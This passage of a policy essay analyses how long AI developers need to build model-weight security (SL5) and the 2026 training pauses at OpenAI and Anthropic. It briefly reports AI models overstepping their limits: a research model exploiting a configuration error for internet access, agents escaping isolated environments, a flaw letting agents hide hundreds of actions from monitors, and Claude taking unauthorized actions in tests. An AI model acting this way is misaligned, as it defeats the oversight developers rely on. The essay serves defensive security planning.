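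Immediately after discovering the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

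The safeguards also had lasting drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and wrote that the security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of jobs still had to be moved to systems that met the requirements.

In September, after the August repairs, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI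 fixed these and barred internet access before resuming training.

Outsiders have limited means of checking such repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this by late October.

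Anthropic's largest effort began before its July disclosures. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Their work in those months included reducing the number of accounts with standing access to the weights and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default.

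That start was timely, but it did not cover the outside tester's systems, where the incidents Anthropic reported in July happened. Anthropic had also been checking only samples of most test transcripts, after the fact. It then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and its riskier reinforcement learning environments. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the training pauses were meant to give the company time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments.

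In November, Anthropic delayed a generation of models. Amodei wrote that the company had put off *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident had prompted the delay.

| Company and time | What stopped | How long | What continued |
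|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Repairs and tests of the environments |
| Anthropic, spring | Most new product features | Mostly until early summer | Security work |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Some research under new controls |
| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
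| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Since resumed | Internal tests, after a brief pause |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Most other training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Attacks on its own research systems |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research |

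### How much notice a halt can replace

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing AI development should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delaying for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On that view, a halt has to last until the slowest essential safeguard is ready. If the margin of the developer in the hacking example covered only the test interval, the developer would have to stop for nine months.

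None of the halts in the table came close to that. OpenAI's two main pauses add up to 25 days, and even Anthropic's delay, unless Anthropic extends it, is about a sixth of what the hacking developer would need. The companies may not have needed more time for the software repairs they were making. Nobody has tested whether a leading developer would stop for most of a year, let alone the three years or more that SL5 might take.

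If competitors' capabilities double every four months, they grow by about 27% during a six-week halt and nearly fivefold during a nine-month one. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leading American company that halted for nine months would therefore probably lose its lead over American competitors and might lose its lead over Chinese ones.

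A halt in training can also shorten the time needed to build safeguards, because it frees researchers to work on security. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring by the time of Amodei's announcement, and that more than 100 further transfers were under way. Extra engineers would help much less if a safeguard depends on a chip that is still at the factory.

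While safeguards are late, the weights of a model that already exists still need guarding. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the research prototype that had taken part, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access (OpenAI, 2026). An encrypted file that nobody uses is easier to protect than a running model, provided the company guards the key, but a company can do this only with a model it doesn't need to use. OpenAI meant to sell Astra and kept testing and training it, so the weights remained in use while the company strengthened their protection.

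Anthropic avoided this problem by stopping earlier. Nobody can steal a model's weights before the model is trained, so a delay before pretraining gives security engineers time without adding risk from that model. Anthropic also moved its sensitive training to isolated clusters, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. However, a developer that stops before pretraining has to act on a forecast of the next model's capabilities, because if it waits for a dangerous test result, it will already have weights to protect.

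### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. If it now goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain in a public risk report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation.

The main argument for the change was that if one company stops alone, less careful competitors take the lead, which may leave the world no safer. Inside Anthropic, the time needed to build safeguards was also part of the case. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next security thresholds within two years. Protecting weights from state-backed attackers by then seemed impossible unless the company halted, which might last years, or adopted security so restrictive that it would slow the company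 almost as much.

The promise may also have distorted the tests it depended on, since nobody at the company would want a result that forced a ruinous halt. The evidence may also stay unclear for a long time, and a company that stopped because of unclear evidence might only look alarmist. Anthropic activated its stronger protections for Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

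Critics replied that flexible rules let a company rationalize whatever it already wants to do, and that dropping a promise encourages competitors to drop theirs. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every competitor did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of staying at the frontier while setting an example of responsible practice. He considers even the company's best practices woefully inadequate, so he doubts that the example justifies the racing.

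The argument about lead times is the most persuasive part of Anthropic's case. A promise to stop for years was never very credible, and engineers who believed it might have planned their work around a halt that would not come. But without the promise, a developer whose safeguards are years away must start them much earlier or accept running the model without them. The distortion of tests is a good reason to let someone other than the developer judge the results, but a weaker reason to remove the consequences, because any rule that penalizes developers for a dangerous result creates the same pressure to distort the tests.

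Anthropic's conduct since February is somewhat better than its critics might have expected. It delayed a major training run even though it had made no fixed promise to do so and, by its own account, no incident had occurred. Outsiders cannot check the delay directly because only Anthropic knew the original start date. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough for training to resume.

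### Stopping together

If competitors stopped at the same time, nobody would lose a lead by waiting for a safeguard. Employees of frontier AI companies made this case in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools.

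At the end of August, Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism as soon as possible. On 12 September, after an essay by Amodei, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Acting on the principle proved harder than agreeing to it, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed to competition at home and abroad, the companies' interest in profit, and opposition from President Trump.

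An agreement between companies might also be illegal, because competitors who jointly decide to slow down can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be allowed, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article. This is one reason to prefer a law. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress either limit the computing power companies use to improve AI or forbid them to train and deploy models above a given capability without suitable safeguards. He preferred the second option, which would give danger thresholds legal force.

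He also proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build its successors, with limited exceptions for safety work. Regulators could extend it considerably. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Ninety days is about as long as Anthropic took to activate its first classifiers, but only a small part of the time needed for a secure data centre. A waiting period also restricts only one use of the finished model, and a thief could still steal the weights. The capability rule fits the problem better because its restriction would last until the safeguard was ready.

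On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a similar ladder, in which a company would have to demonstrate reliable safeguards before moving to the next level of capability. They did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, but leaves regulators to decide which companies those are. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic's safety campaign is part of a strategy to strengthen its market position, and a meaningful pause would need both American and Chinese laboratories to act under the same conditions. Even if both countries agreed to stop training, each would have a strong reason to steal the other's existing models, so developers would still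 have to secure their weights during the pause.

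## Starting the work earlier

A leading developer is unlikely to halt for the three years or more that SL5 may take. A warning that comes three years ahead goes off when models can do very little that testers would recognise as dangerous. A developer can avoid both problems by doing some of the work before the warning. It could prepare the slow parts in advance so that only a short activation remains, set a separate warning for each stage of the project, or start immediately without waiting for a warning.

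### Preparing in advance

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of choosing to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, says three to six months. The page is probably older, since it gives the number of participants as about 50, while the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives 100 on the technical side alone.

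A short activation time lets a developer set its warning much closer to the danger threshold. For the developer with a danger threshold of 160-hour attacks and a doubling time of four months, a safeguard that takes 36 months to build needs its warning at 1/1,024 of the threshold, or 9-minute attacks. If everything but six months of activation is already done, the developer needs ten months' notice, including four for testing and deciding. That is two and a half doublings, which puts the warning at about 1/6 of the threshold, or 28-hour attacks.

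Cutting activation time to three months would raise the warning threshold to 48 hours. By November 2026 the best models could reportedly manage about 40 hours, so a developer with a three-month activation would not yet have had its warning, while one with a six-month activation would have missed its own.

The developer has to do the other 30 months of work before the warning, so that the shielded rooms, secure chips and vetted staff are already in place. Activation would then presumably mean moving the weights into isolated enclaves, cutting the remaining connections and getting researchers used to the stricter rules. If the developer is only halfway through its preparations when the warning comes, it will finish 15 months late.

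The best argument for this approach is that most of the inconvenience of SL5 begins only at activation. Nevo writes of his own proposals that having the tools ready does not in itself slow AI progress or limit how anyone uses the models. A developer could also recover some of the cost by running ordinary work in the new building before activation.

However, nobody has ever activated SL5, so six months is an untested target. Preparations also become outdated as staff leave, the most sensitive jobs come due for fresh vetting every 13 months, and engineers add connections that someone will have to cut. A developer could get a better estimate by timing a drill with an older model. Nevo proposes that American military and intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins and unknown software flaws as a hostile state would. After the drill, such attacks could test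 whether the prepared site can withstand them.

RAND advised in 2024 that developers that have to climb several security levels within a few years should identify the higher-level measures that take longest and start them alongside the lower levels. The lower levels may not take very long. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a developer should be able to put in place step by step within six to 12 months. If a developer spent 12 months on SL3 and only then began a 36-month SL5 project, the two would take 48 months. Doing both at once saves a year, or three doublings, so the warning can be eight times higher.

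However, both jobs may need the same people. Anthropic postponed its inventory of secure components because it moved staff to more urgent improvements. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so a shielded room is of little use while a thief can copy the weights with a stolen password. The early work should therefore go mainly to people the basic measures don't need, such as architects, chip designers and employment lawyers.

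### An emergency site for a finished model

Preparation could also start with pilot sites much smaller than a full SL5 data centre. Nevo proposes that the American defence or energy department fund them. The sites would be used to test components, train staff and handle sensitive government work. They would also serve as "emergency" secure facilities for models found after training to need the strongest protection.

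In the hacking example, the developer might discover in testing that its newest model had already crossed the danger threshold. It could carry the weights to the site on encrypted disks, erase its other copies, and let a few approved users run the model there. The developer would need an agreement with the site's owner and a tested procedure for the move, but would not need to have predicted which model would be dangerous.

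In 2024, RAND judged SL5 not yet possible and called for more research on running models in normal use at that level. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that purpose-built sites that only run trained models can be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

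The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergencies and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints make them unsuitable for general use. A developer could not continue training its model there, and most customers could not use the model. Moving the model would also not secure a copy that had already been stolen. Such a site is still the most practical of the ideas for weights that already exist, because a developer without SL5 would otherwise have to lock the model away or leave it where it is. RAND recommended detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so a developer could not count on having such a site in 2026.

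### A warning for each stage

A secure data centre doesn't require all its money at the start, so the developer can set separate warnings for design, purchasing, construction and activation, and release the budget for each stage when its warning goes off.

Suppose the 36-month project costs $2 billion, divided as in the table below. These figures are invented, though Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions. The notice for each stage must cover the remaining work, plus four months for testing and deciding.

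| Stage | Duration | Cost | Notice needed | Warning, if the danger threshold is 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 months | $20 million | 40 months | 9 minutes |
| Purchase of slow items | 8 months | $180 million | 32 months | 38 minutes |
| Construction | 14 months | $1.6 billion | 24 months | 2.5 hours |
| Activation | 6 months | $200 million | 10 months | 28 hours |

If capability grows steadily, each approval arrives just as the previous stage ends, so staging causes no delay. If growth stalls before the construction warning, the developer has spent $200 million instead of $2 billion. The developer also makes the biggest decision when tests are more informative, because a model that can do two and a half hours of work can at least attempt a small attack.

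METR's time horizons allow a rough check of the staged plan, although they measure mostly software tasks. GPT-4o would have set off the design warning in May 2024, o1 the purchase warning that December, and Claude Opus 4.5 the construction warning in November 2025. After a month to decide, 14 months to build and six to activate, the site would have been ready in August 2027. If the best models had a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and it doubled every four months, they would reach 160 hours in July 2027. The staged plan would have been about a month late, and the developer would have committed only a tenth of the money before November 2025.

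If the developer ignored the purchase warning and ordered the slow items only when the construction warning came, it would finish eight months late. By then its models would be capable of 640-hour attacks. The delay could be much longer for secure chips, since a developer that misses the design phase of one chip generation may have to wait for the next.

The shielding a developer needs depends on whether it wants to stop theft alone or sabotage as well. Skipping the design stage seems to save eight months, but a developer that buys equipment before settling this may have to buy it again.

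The main objection is that the early warnings are nearly as hard to interpret as a single early warning. A test in which a model does 9 or 38 minutes of work provides very little evidence about attacks on a bank, so the developer is approving the first two stages based on a forecast. But those stages cost $200 million of the $2 billion total, so the developer can afford them even if the forecast is wrong.

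Staging also gives managers four chances to postpone instead of one. If each approval has a 90% chance of coming on time, the chance that all four come on time is 66%. A board could reduce this problem by approving the whole budget in advance and requiring a written reason to withhold any part of it. That would preserve most of the savings, since the developer could still stop if progress slowed.

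### Starting without a warning

If a safeguard would take longer to build than the most pessimistic plausible forecast allows, waiting for a warning is pointless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He thought AGI, AI able to do the work of human experts, was a real possibility within three to four years. He expected that protecting its weights from hostile states would take many years, because it would require new hardware and very different data centres that engineers would have to improve over several rounds. He concluded that a crash effort had to begin immediately. Otherwise, a developer on the verge of far more powerful AI would have to choose between pressing ahead with weights that China could steal and waiting for the security work while its lead shrank.

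Much of his essay concerns competition with China, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on it. The argument assumes only that the work takes a long time and that there is a reasonable chance the dangerous model will arrive before it is finished. Someone who thinks such models are decades away can reject the second premise, but a developer that publicly expects them within a few years would find it harder to reject.

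Thiergart and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting back from a target date. In their March 2026 draft, they write that keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". With a lead time of 36 months, a developer that started that month would finish in March 2029, and one that started a year later would miss the target.

Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, went further in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They wanted a new data centre with security built in from the start. Otherwise, Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report*, the country could end up with dozens of sites that nobody can make secure enough.

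The most obvious risk of starting early is wasted money. If the dangerous model never arrives, or SL3 turns out to be enough, the developer will have paid a lot for security it didn't need. Leaving security out can also waste money. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the policy institute IAPS, notes that adding security features at the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only way to add them.

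Suppose security adds 10% to the cost of a new site, but converting the finished site would add 50%. Building security in from the start is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 20%. If conversion is impossible and the developer would have to build a second site, that threshold falls to 10%. These percentages are invented too, but they suggest that a developer already building data centres doesn't need to be sure it will want SL5.

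Lost productivity is a stronger objection. Aschenbrenner considered a security regime that slowed research by 10%, and argued that America would do better to keep its lead at 90% of full speed than to lose it entirely to theft. That comparison favours his argument too much, because it assumes that without the extra security everything will be stolen at once. A single company working at 90% speed for three years would fall 3.6 months behind. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer could lose its whole lead this way.

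Aschenbrenner's other reply is more convincing. He expected the government to demand strict security eventually, and thought that imposing it suddenly would slow research much more than tightening it gradually. A developer can also avoid most of the slowdown by preparing the site without activating it.

Designs also go out of date. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that racks of AI chips now use between 30 and 250 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling above 100 kilowatts. Older data centres can't run such racks without rebuilding. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, a rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips can do 2.5 times as much work running models as a rack of the previous generation, Blackwell. Rubin also introduced encryption across the whole rack, so a developer that bought its chips a generation early would have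 missed a security feature it needed.

The rules are changing too. The SL5 standard is at version 0.1, and NIST, the American standards agency, published only a first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July. This is a good reason to delay some of the work, but not all. Land, legal advice, staff vetting and contract terms should keep their value through several generations of chips. The developer can build in spare power and cooling capacity, and buy the chips as late as the schedule permits.

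### When competitors don't follow

A developer that invests alone may lose ground to competitors that don't. Nevo adds that companies would suffer only a fraction of the harm if their models were stolen or secretly sabotaged, so they would spend too little even without competition. A careless competitor could also undo much of the benefit, since a state that wants a powerful hacking model can steal one from the developer with the weakest security.

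Nevo proposes a national programme lasting two to three years. The White House would coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the government's research funders. These bodies would develop hardware, software, staff screening and secure sites, and companies could adopt the results when they needed them. The government would own the full-scale sites and companies would help run them, much as with the energy department's national laboratories. He also suggests a reserve of critical AI components, modelled on the country's oil reserve, for use in a rapid expansion.

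A national programme would share the cost and leave no single company at a disadvantage. The government also has abilities that companies lack. A security expert whom Aschenbrenner cites thought that, even after a private crash programme, China would probably still be able to steal the weights if it made this its top priority. However, a national programme replaces one slow decision-maker with several, and a developer that waits for the government adds the government's delay in deciding to its own.

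By 2026 the American government's guidance was still a draft. NIST wrote it in response to a call for standards in the administration's AI Action Plan and accepted comments until 25 September, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The guidance is voluntary for companies, but Mondaq notes that earlier NIST standards have become conditions of government contracts. That could eventually lead reluctant competitors to adopt this one too, but a developer that needs a secure site in 2029 can't wait to see whether they do.

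### How early is early enough

A developer that starts without a warning needs another way to choose its starting date. Starting too late exposes the weights, while starting too early ties up money. If b is the cost of finishing a month late and h the cost of finishing a month early, the developer should allow enough time to be ready with probability

P = b / (b + h)

Adding one more month to the schedule saves b if the project would otherwise have been late, and costs h if it would have been on time anyway. Adding months is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected cost, which happens when the probability of finishing on time is b/(b + h). Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

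Suppose the lead time averages 36 months, with a standard deviation of 12, and finishing a month late is nine times as bad as finishing a month early. P is then 9/10. In a normal distribution, the 90% point is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the developer should allow 36 + 1.28 × 12, or about 51 months.

| Cost of a late month, compared with an early one | Chance of being ready on time | Time to allow |
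|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 36 months |
| Twice as much | 67% | 41 months |
| 9 times | 90% | 51 months |
| 99 times | 99% | 64 months |

Raising the cost ratio from nine to 99 adds only 13 months to the answer, so a developer can use the rule with a crude guess at the cost of a theft.

The ratio depends on whose losses are counted. A company that would bear only part of the harm might judge being a month late twice as bad as being a month early, while the public would judge it nine times as bad. The company would then start ten months later than the public would want, which illustrates Nevo's point about harm to outsiders.

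Assuming a normal distribution makes little difference at 90%. A skewed distribution with the same average and spread, in which long delays are more likely than equally early finishes, gives 52 months instead of 51. The gap is larger at 99%, where the skewed distribution gives 73 months instead of 64. An error in the average matters more. London's flood planners had to raise one of their estimates by a factor of two or three. If the average turned out to be 72 months instead of 36, a developer that had allowed 51 months would be 21 months late on average.

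The calculation also treats the date of the dangerous model as known. If that date has a standard deviation of 12 months, independent of construction delays, the combined standard deviation is 17 months and the developer should allow 58 months.

Suppose unprotected weights have a 2% chance of being stolen in any month, and a theft would do $50 billion of damage. A late month then costs $1 billion on average. If the finished $2 billion site costs 12% a year in interest and upkeep, an early month costs $20 million. The ratio is 50 to 1, and the rule gives about 61 months. The cost of a late month may also rise over time. As models improve, thieves will try harder and a theft will do more damage, so the developer should allow more time still. But a developer willing to stop and lock its model away can limit the cost of a late month to the cost of the halt.

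The rule does not work if the safeguard may never be needed, because the site could then stand unused forever. In that case, it makes sense for the developer to start early but spend in stages, beginning the design on the date the rule gives and releasing the construction money only if models are still improving as expected.

For a developer starting a 36-month project at the end of 2026, the rule mostly shows how late the project would be. The developer would have an even chance of finishing by the end of 2029 and a 90% chance by spring 2031, but on the recent trend, models would reach the 160-hour threshold in mid-2027.

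### Whether AI or extra staff can shorten the work

Developers may hope to recover some of this time with their own models. In 2025 Nevo noted that Google and Microsoft credited AI with up to 30% of their code, and much of security work is coding. Leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines, which no human team could check thoroughly. But Nevo expected attackers to benefit sooner, because defenders have to evaluate a new tool, get approval for it and install it on critical systems.

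The clearest case of AI helping is OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026, when its own agents found the flaws it had to fix. Eleven days is quick for such repairs, but it is hard to say how much time the agents saved without a comparable search by people. Finding flaws is also easier to automate than building a new system. OpenAI's agents still needed help with most tasks in some kinds of infrastructure coding.

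Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could plant material that compromises a model doing security work. The developer therefore has to check the model's output. If careful checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, AI won't shorten the schedule much.

Extra staff helped visibly at Anthropic, where most of the teams that switched to security work in spring 2026 had met their targets by early summer. The targets were mainly changes to software and access rules, which engineers can divide among many teams. The postponed inventory of secure components is also evidence that a shortage of people was delaying the slower work. But at SL5, new staff would need vetting before they could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, so a developer has to recruit them well before activation.

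In the staged example, AI and extra staff would probably help most with design and activation. If they halved the time both stages take, the project would take 29 months instead of 36. The first warning would rise from 9 minutes to 32, which is still too low to be informative. The activation warning would rise from 28 hours to 48, which is more useful because the developer could wait longer before asking its researchers to work under SL5 rules.

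Purchasing and construction would still take 22 months. TIME reports that many data centre parts come mostly or only from China and are on back order for years. More engineers can't speed up those deliveries, so the developer has to place the orders sooner.
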